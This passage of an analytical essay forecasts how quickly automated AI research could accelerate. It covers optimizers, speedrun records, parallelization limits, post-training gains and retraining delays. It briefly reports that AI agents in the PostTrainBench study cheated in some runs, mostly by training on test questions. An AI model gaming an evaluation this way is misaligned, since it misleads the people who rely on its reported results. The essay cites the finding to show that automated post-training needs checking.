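The optimizer, the rule that turns each batch's corrections into changes in the weights, also affects how large a batch can be. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones, Muon and SOAP. AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP still trained well with up to 100 million tokens per batch. In one test on 3 trillion tokens, tripling the batch to 75 million tokens would cut the number of steps from about 120,000 to about 40,000, ignoring a short period of smaller batches at the start. With Muon, the model trained with the tripled batch did slightly better on one general knowledge test than the model trained with the standard batch, but worse on a harder version of the test.

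These models had an advantage with large batches that some designs lack, because they send each token to only a few of their many small sub-networks, called experts. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, the average expert processes about 3% of the batch, so even a huge batch is modest for most of the weights. The runs were also small. The largest used about 5 × 10^22 operations, one seven-thousandth of Grok 3's computation.

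Khona and colleagues also reduced the time that chips spend waiting for each other. While a chip computes with one group of layers, it fetches the updated weights for the next group. Some of the communication therefore overlaps with computation, but the steps and layers still have to run one after another.

Much of the large-batch penalty may come from a tiny fraction of the directions in which a model's weights can move. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) increased the batch size 16-fold partway through training a small language model, which made its results worse. They then kept the small-batch updates in only 768 of about 85 million directions, choosing those where the error changes most sharply. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap with small-batch training over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in 768 random directions instead made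 almost no difference. The results suggest that an optimizer could allow much larger batches by treating a few directions differently, although the experiment's own method isn't faster because it still requires the small-batch updates.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines the critical batch size in the same way, as the size at which training needs twice the minimum number of updates. Each update also involves an extra wait, because the model must generate its attempts one token at a time before it can learn from them. Longer attempts therefore slow each update even when the batch size is ideal.

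### Records on a fixed target

Developers can reach a fixed level of performance much faster than they used to. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with about 124 million weights, to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. The target and hardware stay the same, so any improvement comes from software.

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record started at 45 minutes in early 2024. Contributors had cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025 and, after a pause of about half a year, reached 2 minutes 20 seconds later in 2025. In June 2026, a post on the aggregator Backlist (2026) reported a fall from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. It credited the entry to a company called Recursive and described it as "AI-for-AI work".

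The total speed-up is 35-fold, with a factor of 15 in roughly the first year and a factor of 2.3 in the following 17 months. AI's contribution to the June record was small, about 3%, but it came after people had already found the easy gains, so it is weak evidence of what the same AI could do on a problem people had worked on less.

AI agents have also reduced the number of steps, which matters most for the minimum run length. For *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two coding agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts steps instead of seconds. The agents could change the optimizer, training schedule, initial weights and some other settings. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. This 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours.

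A similar contest for models that make predictions from tables shows how quickly a less optimised program can improve. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speed-up, in its first set of records. The best entry needed 22 times fewer training datasets, so processing them about 3.7 times faster would account for the rest of the speed-up.

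### How far small results carry over

A speedrun is a poor test of the limits on large clusters because all eight chips fit in one machine, so contestants don't have to coordinate thousands of machines. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* adds that the contest misses effects that depend on scale, and that contestants can exploit quirks of the benchmark.

Some methods carry over to larger models. Muon was among the improvements behind the three-minute speedrun record, and Khona and colleagues later found that it beat AdamW in models with up to 72 billion weights. But SOAP, with its original settings and large batches, caused temporary swings in a model with 621 million weights, which still trained successfully, while the same problem ruined the run of a model with 8 billion weights. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by using current data in every step. A team that had tested only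 the smaller model could have missed how serious it was.

The best method can also change with batch size. Dang and colleagues used a benchmark derived from the speedrun and tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million an older optimizer, Shampoo, was best and SOAP came third. The method that works best at a small contest's batch sizes may therefore be the wrong choice when a developer uses large batches to shorten a frontier run.

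Chan and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, as an example of advances in training efficiency. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chips, by an average of 23%. This cut the training time of Gemini, its frontier model family, by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Making training runs much shorter requires improvements across the whole process, or a method that needs much less training.

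### Too many researchers at once

Other parts of AI research besides training runs also have to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overestimate what a sudden increase in researchers can do, because they assume no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

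Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology: the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, limits effective research effort. He distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. The standard result holds.
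- It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

The growth equation can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^p, where A is software quality, and that this limit applies from the start. Research effort is then proportional to A^p instead of A, and

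N = 1/(λp − β)

With λ = 1, β = 0.8 and a first doubling that takes one month, N is 5 and the explosion takes 7.7 months if p is 1. If p falls to 0.9, N rises to 10 and the explosion takes 14.9 months. At p = 0.8, growth is only exponential, and below 0.8 it slows down. A small shortfall in parallelization technology can therefore delay the explosion more than retraining does under the N + 1 rule. Nobody has measured p, so the example shows only how sensitive a forecast is to p.

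### Training, experiments and coordination

Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research: the sequences of computation inside training runs and experiments, and the coordination of researchers. Splitting the first bottleneck into training runs and experiments helps in estimating the retraining delay.

| Bottleneck | What sets the limit | What could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Number of steps and time per step | Larger batches, fewer layers, methods that need less training |
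| Experiments | Number of rounds and time per round | Smaller experiments, better predictions of their results |
| Coordination | How many researchers can do different, useful work at once | Better ways to divide tasks and share results |

Suppose a new recipe needs five rounds of experiments, each taking three days and depending on the results of the last. The research would take at least 15 days even with a million researchers, who could try more ideas in each round but couldn't run the fifth round before the fourth. They also couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and Trammell calculates that storing them all would take an impossibly large structure.

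Coordination limits how much a larger workforce adds. For example, if a thousand AI researchers have the same idea, 999 of them waste their effort. But coordination doesn't set a minimum time for a particular piece of work.

Only the final training run counts toward the retraining delay. The other two would slow down AI research even if every improvement took effect in existing models immediately. Adding them to the delay could count them twice if λ is low, since a low λ may already account for duplicated work and time spent waiting for experiments.

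Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This could show when extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. Every group needs the same time limit, because otherwise the growing difficulty of the problem could be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel. Prime Intellect's test comes close to this design, but it didn't compare groups of different sizes. The paper accompanying Trammell's report also proposes studying the history of the NanoGPT speedrun to find which improvements people could have discovered at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

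### Raising the limits

The main counterargument is that better technology raises these limits too. Trammell accepts this, and doesn't claim that the limits will necessarily delay an explosion. A factory with better robots and an accurate simulator might be rebuilt far faster than today's engineers could manage. Automated researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records instantly. He expects this to bring a large one-time improvement, after which further gains would again require research. AI systems could also make progress by getting better at choosing experiments, without any increase in their number.

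Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better hardware, with a tenfold cut in the delays between and within chips and much faster networks, would raise the efficient limit for a three-month training run on H100s from 2 × 10^28 operations to about 5 × 10^31. But a software intelligence explosion would have to run on existing hardware. Faster kernels could remove part of the 9 microseconds per multiplication, but the network delay would remain.

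The remaining ways to shorten a training run are larger batches, shallower networks and methods that help a model learn more from each step. Recent work on optimizers suggests that there is still room for progress on larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much performance a model loses when its developer makes it wider and shallower. AI researchers could study both questions, but SOAP's failure at 8 billion weights suggests that some of the experiments would have to be large, and those would also take time.

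## Counting progress that needs no new training run

Developers can make an existing model more efficient, give it better tools or train it further, which improves the AI workforce within hours or weeks instead of months. Davidson leaves these gains out of the retraining model in his Forethought note, but says they could allow a very fast takeoff if they are large. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training of the same model as a way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go. To estimate the delay, we therefore need to know what share of software progress reaches the workforce without training a model from scratch.

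The share of progress that needs no new training run has to be measured in doublings, because improvements multiply. If software improves 16-fold in a year, which is four doublings, and developers could have got one of those doublings by upgrading last year's model, the share is a quarter.

### The routes and their costs

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure such gains. Its unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C performs as well after an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

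Many of the estimated gains are lower bounds because they come from results in other papers, not new experiments. Toolformer, for example, is a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than 20. Toolformer hardly improved on translation, so the gain for that task was about 1.

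Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, at least on the tests they suited. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. The table gives one example of each route that changes what a model can do, and converts the computation required into time on chips that needed 100 days for pretraining.

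| Route | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Time on the same chips | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on some tests, about 1 on translation | 0.1% | 2 hours | unchanged |
| Scaffolds | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | none | about 80× |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | InstructGPT, which learned from human preferences | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 7 hours | unchanged |
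| Continued training on new data | A language model trained further on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | 10% | 10 days | unchanged |
| Old weights in an altered design | RETRO, which looks up similar text while it writes | 43 on one data set, almost none on two others | under 3.3% | 3 days | under 1.1× |

A scaffold is the surrounding software that manages a model's tools, memory and sequence of actions. RETRO is a partial exception to the rule that a new design needs a new model. Its developers took a finished model, added less than a tenth as many new weights as it already had, and trained the result on 3% of the original data.

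The remaining route is to run models more efficiently, which leaves capability unchanged but allows more copies on the same chips. One method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Engineers can install these improvements as soon as they work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on falling prices, that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. But that estimate compares different models, so it includes gains from small new models that match older, larger ones, and those small models required new training runs. Quantization is also limited. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts memory fourfold, and two more halvings would reduce each weight to a single bit.

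Better tools can also reduce running costs. OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 write small programs that call tools and filter the results, so it finishes some tasks with fewer tokens and fewer model calls.

Many scaffolds use more computation per answer, so a fixed stock of chips can run fewer copies of the model. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on several tests about as much as a ninefold increase in training computation would, but each answer took up to ten times as much computation. If it takes the full ten times, the developer can run only a tenth as many copies. When research effort rises in proportion to training efficiency, as Chan and colleagues assume, each copy is nine times as good and the net effect is a small loss. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to about two doublings in the number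 of copies, in which case step-by-step reasoning multiplies research effort by about 9²/10, or eight. Anyone who adds up compute-equivalent gains without subtracting the extra computation per answer will overestimate the share of progress that needs no new training run.

The table's reinforcement learning costs are also out of date. The earlier estimate for a whole generation included two months for reinforcement learning and testing, and an idea added at that stage still has to wait for both.

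### How much now comes from post-training

Reasoning models are the clearest evidence that post-training has become more important. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to match o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, on tests of graduate-level science and competition maths. With software improving tenfold a year, that is a year's progress from one innovation. But the estimate applies to the kinds of problem that suit reinforcement learning best, and part of the gain comes from the extra computation that o1 uses for each answer.

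OpenAI then concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, so GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI's researchers did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the company's work on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning and alignment, so OpenAI evidently did not think post-training alone was enough.

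The best way to measure the fast share would be to follow one pretrained model over time and compare its gains with the frontier's. The Kimi K2 models from the Chinese developer Moonshot nearly allow this. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 146.1 in November 2025 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 in April 2026. Over the same period, the score of OpenAI's best listed model rose from 150.5 to 157.9. If the Kimi models all descend from one pretrained model, as their names suggest, they gained 5.3 points while OpenAI's frontier gained 7.4, which would put the fast share at about 70%. By June, OpenAI's best score was 161.3, while a new coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored slightly below K2.6. Measured from November to June, the share falls to about half.

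Both figures are weak evidence. The index doesn't record which models share weights, the uncertainty intervals for the Kimi scores overlap, and a follower can copy the leaders' methods. The calculation also assumes that each point on the index represents the same number of doublings. The upgrades may also have taken a lot of computation. Epoch AI's estimate of training computation is 38% higher for K2.5 than for K2 Thinking. If Moonshot used the difference to train the same model further, that would be like extending a 100-day run by 38 days.

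### Agents that train other models

AI agents can now do some of this work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. The study used four models and seven tests, and the agents chose their own data and methods. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models scored 51.1%.

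By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0% with the same four models and time limit. The best general-purpose agents scored 36.2% using GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.9% using Claude Opus 4.8, so the newest models might do better still.

Some of the early gains were easy because pretrained models often fail these tests by answering in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt raise their average to 18.1% without any training. TrainExplorer closes almost two-thirds of the gap between that score and the official versions. It beats the official versions on function calling (producing correct commands for other software), 92% to 85%, but scores only 11% on competition maths, against their 29%. An agent that trains for one test also has an easier job than a developer that needs one model to do everything.

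Three pairs of results show that the agents' own performance depends heavily on their scaffolds. In each pair, both agents run on the same model, but one uses a general-purpose scaffold and the other uses a scaffold designed for post-training.

| Model running the agent | Score with general scaffold | Score with specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 7.5% | 33.4% (ANDES) |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 26.9% (AutoTrainess) |
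| GLM-5.2 | 31.7% | 39.0% (TrainExplorer) |

GLM-4.7 achieved nothing with a general scaffold. With ANDES, a tool for generating training data, it did slightly better than the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 did with a general scaffold. The two stronger models gained only seven or eight points with ANDES. By comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, released only four months later, added 17 points in OpenAI's own scaffold.

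*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo (2026)* trains agents on many post-training tasks, so the skill becomes part of the model's weights instead of its scaffold.

Automated post-training also needs checking, which takes time. Rank and colleagues found signs of cheating, mostly training on the test questions, in 12 of 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent they tested.

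### OpenAI Five

None of these results compares an altered model with one trained from scratch. The best such comparison comes from OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team kept training one model for ten months while they added observations and actions, supported more characters, and adapted to new versions of the game. In August 2018 they doubled the size of the network's main layer, which increased the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million.

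The team called these changes surgery. In the simplest case, they added units to a layer, gave the connections into them random weights, and set the connections out of them to zero. The enlarged network then produced exactly the same output as before, and training could gradually make use of the new units. Random weights on the outgoing connections would have added noise to the rest of the network and destroyed what it had learned. For some changes, such as a new version of the game, the team could match the old network's behavior only approximately.

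The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the team trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch with the final design.

| | OpenAI Five, altered in training | Rerun, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Calendar time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 when it beat the champions, 820 ± 50 at the end | 150 ± 5 |
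| Results | Beat the champions 2–0; won 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. The paper's main text dates the end of Rerun to 12 June, but only the appendix's date of 12 July fits a two-month run. The ten months include restarts and abandoned changes, and OpenAI Five trained for only 180 days. The computation figure covers only the updates to the network's weights, which were about 30% of the total cost. The 99.4% is less impressive than it looks because it includes 3,140 games that human players abandoned.

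Without reuse, twenty fresh runs of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten, and about 3,000 petaflop/s-days instead of 770. Berner and colleagues admit that in practice the team would have made fewer changes. The team also moved to the latest version of the game eight days before the championship match, which would have been impossible with a fresh run. Surgery meant that they always had a strong player on which to test the next idea. This would matter even more in automated AI research, because the model being altered could also be doing the research.

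The fresh run, Rerun, however, used about a fifth of the computation and almost always beat the altered model. It was still improving when the team stopped it, while the altered model had levelled off at a lower skill. A developer could not have saved the other four-fifths by starting with Rerun, because the final design came out of those ten months of experiments. But the result is evidence against the assumption in Davidson's spreadsheets that a developer can keep adding to old weights forever without losing quality.

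A sensible developer would probably alter the current model while the design is changing, then train a new one when enough improvements have accumulated. OpenAI's two runs together took about 12 months of training and 970 petaflop/s-days, far less than twenty fresh runs would have taken. How well this carries over to language models is uncertain, because OpenAI Five was a small network by today's standards and learned only one game.

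### Whether the gains run out

Ord's example of a short loop that would quickly run out of gains is an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold but keeps the same model. It might make some improvements, but he thinks it is very unlikely to take off.

Several results support his view. OpenAI Five's performance levelled off below Rerun's. In PostTrainBench, the models that Claude Opus 4.5 trained stopped improving after about five hours. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they repeated their estimates with newer models and different tests. Specialised scaffolds also added less to the two stronger agents than to GLM-4.7.

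The word "quickly" is harder to defend. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still making progress at ten hours, so the five-hour plateau was a limit of one agent, not of the models it was training. Almost all the early agents chose supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples, and then adjusted the details instead of trying another method. TrainExplorer switched strategies in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the same model in a general scaffold. The best score for the same four pretrained models rose from 23% to 39% in eight months, so they could be improved much more than the first agents managed.

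That rise doesn't refute Ord, because better agents produced it. The models being trained stayed the same while developers replaced the agents training them, possibly with ones built on new pretraining. Nobody has published a test in which a system with fixed pretrained weights improves itself for months and researchers record when it stops improving.

A new pretrained model can also make further post-training gains possible, since many enhancements only become effective once a model is large enough, as Davidson and colleagues point out. Pretraining and post-training are therefore partly complements, and the share of progress that needs no new training run probably starts high when a new model arrives and falls as developers use up the easy improvements. A forecaster should average this share over a whole model generation, including the flat period at the end.

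### A calculation with two channels

The simplest calculation is a weighted average. Suppose an improvement to pretraining takes 6.5 months to reach the workforce, as in the earlier estimate, an improvement to reinforcement learning takes two months, and a better scaffold takes almost no time. If their shares of progress are 40%, 40% and 20%, the average delay is

0.4 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.4 months

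or about half the delay for pretraining alone. These shares are only an illustration.

An average doesn't capture the feedback, because improvements that arrive early also speed up the search for the rest. Davidson's two spreadsheets, with and without retraining, provide the end points for a better calculation. Let s be the share of progress that arrives at once. As before, R is cumulative research, e is effective training compute, and R^r is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers' productivity is then

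P = (R^r)^s × e^(1−s)

with R′ = P/60 and e′ = R^r/200. Setting s to 0 or 1 recovers the two spreadsheets. For r = 1.5, where N is 3, and a first run of 100 days, integrating the equations numerically gives these results:

| Share that arrives at once | Months to infinity | Delay from retraining (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| 25% | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 5.9 | 2.0 |
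| 100% | 3.9 | 0 |

If half of progress needs no new training run, the delay from retraining falls by 58%, which is more than proportional. A share of a little under 40% is enough to bring the explosion below the ten months that Davidson considers a likely minimum. At his central guess of N = 5, a share of one half shortens the explosion from 29 months to 17. The explosion would still take 8 months if no progress needed a new training run.

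The fast channel also changes what happens if the delay in the slow channel never gets shorter. The theorem that a fixed delay rules out singular growth no longer applies, and the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β+sλ) × A(t−D)^((1−s)λ)

where c now includes the constants. Over any period shorter than D, the last factor depends only on software that already exists, so growth can reach infinity only if the exponent on current software is above 1. That requires sλ to be larger than β, or

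s > 1/r

The fast share must stay above 72% if r is 1.39, but half is enough if r is 2. The share would have to stay that high indefinitely, and Ord doubts that it will.

Fast gains can matter even if they run out. Suppose better tools and post-training double the researchers' productivity at the start of the explosion, and every later improvement requires a new training run. In the same equations with r = 1.5, the explosion then takes 10 months instead of 15. A one-time tenfold gain would cut it to 4 months. Retraining would then account for an even larger part of the remaining time, because without it the explosion would take 12 days. Gains already included in the starting pace don't count here, because the forecast would include them twice.

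## Turning the delay into a takeoff forecast

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from full automation of AI research to far greater capability. One published model relevant to takeoff speed includes the retraining delay explicitly, another includes it in a general speed-up factor, and others leave it out.

### Where published models put the delay

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (August 2025) includes a version that explicitly models retraining, using the N + 1 rule. In their headline forecast, an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, from hardware and software together. They attribute half of that progress to software and hold the stock of chips fixed, so compressing three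 years of total progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress in that year.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and caps software at 6 to 16 factors of ten above its starting level. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They assume that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk, which makes the predicted takeoff faster, and that the company gets no new chips, which makes it slower. Retraining hardly changes the odds, because they count training time as part of the initial speed-up.

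The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, estimates how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI help, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. The retraining delay is included in those speed-up factors. The median forecast is about a year from an AI that codes better than any human to superintelligence, with wide error margins. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that.

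If the human-only estimate includes training runs, this method shortens them as much as everything else. *AI 2027* forecasts that a superhuman coder would speed up progress fivefold and a superhuman researcher 417-fold, which would cut a 100-day run to 20 days and then to about six hours. Limits on how much of a run can happen in parallel would probably start to matter before runs became that short. The scenario partly answers this objection, because its fictional developer updates one model's weights every day and never really finishes training it.

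In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa describes a simpler version of the same group's later AI Futures Model. This version, from February 2026, has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. It leaves out retraining by making the share of research that AI can do depend on effective training compute at the same moment, so a better algorithm helps immediately. Leaving out the delay makes the predicted date somewhat too early. Other evidence now suggests that 2032 is too late. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's November findings puts full automation less than a year away.

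Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model both hardware and software research. According to Chan and colleagues, they find that fast enough automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Their paper gives conditions under which research labour reaches infinity at a finite date, which can't happen in a model with a fixed delay in every loop. Ord describes A in their model as a measure of computational efficiency, so leaving out retraining is reasonable for the software half. The hardware loop has longer delays, since better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A realistic delay would therefore probably change the hardware half more than the software half.

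### How a lag changes the odds

Davidson and Houlden's 60% depends on whether their initial speed-up includes the wait for new models. That speed-up is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated how much full automation would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from twofold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5, or about 10 for software alone. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14. These estimates may leave out the wait, since a researcher thinking about better experiments and fewer bugs could easily forget that the resulting model still has to train for three months.

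If software progress kept its initial pace for the whole first year, three years of overall progress in that year would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Davidson and Houlden give equal weight to every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32, so the chance of three years is ln(32/6)/ln(16), or 60%, and the chance of ten years is 17%. Both results of this rough calculation are close to those of the full simulation, though partly by luck. For three years of progress within four months, the same calculation gives 21%, while the simulation gives about 40%.

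Suppose each discovery reaches the models in use only after a fixed lag. With a lag of 100 days, the models in use at the end of the year incorporate 265 days of accelerated research. Reaching three years of progress then requires a speed-up of 6 × 365/265, or about 8.3.

| Lag between discovery and use | Chance of three years' progress in the first year | Chance of ten years' progress in the first year |
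|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 17% |
| 30 days | 57% | 14% |
| 100 days | 49% | 5% |
| 6.5 months | 32% | 0% |

The 6.5 months in the last row is the earlier estimate of how long a pretraining idea takes to reach the automated workforce. The table exaggerates the effect of retraining because it leaves out tools, post-training and other improvements that arrive sooner. It also leaves out models already in training when full automation arrives. Still, a 100-day lag affects the ten-year forecast much more than the three-year one.

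### Forecasts for different scenarios

The next table shows how many months pass between full automation and capabilities reaching infinity in Davidson's model. The two figures marked "Davidson" come from his Forethought note. The others are calculated with the two-channel equations from the previous section, in which some progress takes effect immediately and the rest takes effect only after training.

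| Automation and first run | N = 3, nothing arrives at once | N = 3, 25% arrives at once | N = 3, 75% arrives at once | N = 5, 25% arrives at once | N = 5, 75% arrives at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, 100 days | 16 (Davidson) | 11.5 | 5.9 | 23.1 | 12.1 |
| Sudden, 30 days | 10 (Davidson) | 7.4 | 5.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Gradual, originally 100 or 30 days | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 9.9 |

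Davidson's spreadsheets give estimates about a month longer than the equations do, so his two figures are slightly too high to compare directly with the other figures in their rows. In the gradual row, the developer has already brought its training runs to between 24 and 29 days by the time of full automation. Training and research are then in balance, and the runs' earlier length no longer matters.

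The difference between sudden and gradual automation almost disappears if the first training run takes 30 days. Gradual automation would be no faster than sudden automation if training runs stayed at 100 days throughout. The length of training runs at full automation therefore matters more to a forecast than how suddenly automation happens.

The share of progress that arrives at once matters most when runs are long. With N = 3 and a 100-day run, raising that share from 25% to 75% saves 5.6 months, compared with two months in the gradual case. Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. With N = 5, four of the six cases take at least ten months and the other two take 9.9. With N = 3, five of the six cases where some progress arrives at once take less than ten months.

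These figures all assume the initial pace in Davidson's spreadsheets, about ten times the pace in early 2025. If research started at twice that initial pace, the forecast for N = 3, a 100-day run and a 25% share would fall from 11.5 months to 7.4. The forecast would fall by less than half because the chips would still take just as long to repeat the first training run. The final stretch of each forecast also requires extremely short runs, so the figures are better for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date.

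One way to turn the table into a forecast is to give equal weight to N = 3 and N = 5, to a 25% and a 75% share, and to the sudden 100-day case and the gradual case. The average is then 11 months, and half of the eight scenarios finish in under ten months. All eight assume that progress accelerates, which Davidson and Houlden consider about 60% likely, so the chance that an explosion both happens and finishes within ten months is about 30%. Someone who thinks labs will still be using 100-day runs, and that few improvements can skip them, would put the chance much lower.

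### The acceleration at Anthropic

Nobody can yet check these forecasts against a real explosion, but there is some evidence about the starting conditions. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express reported that, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

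METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2. That is a substantial contribution from AI systems that mostly assist human researchers and don't yet replace them, and it is larger than some well-informed people expected. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

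These results favour gradual over sudden automation, as do data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Better monitoring might prevent failures from wasting days of training, and faster launches might shorten the gap between runs, but neither reduces the computation a run needs.

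The doubling at Anthropic is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it first appears, because an earlier acceleration can be explained without automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration is apparently in addition to most of the earlier one. METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

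We can infer little about generation time from METR's figure, because progress can double in more than one way. A developer whose generations take eight months and make software four times as good could double its pace by achieving the same fourfold improvement every four months, or a 16-fold improvement every eight months. After a few generations, average score growth would be the same in both cases, but only the four-month generations would shorten the delay.

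A faster rise on the index also doesn't show how much training efficiency has improved. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so better software is the likely cause, but better software includes gains from post-training and data as well as pretraining. Infobae reports that METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered long training runs.

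### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss shows more directly the kind of progress that retraining delays. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

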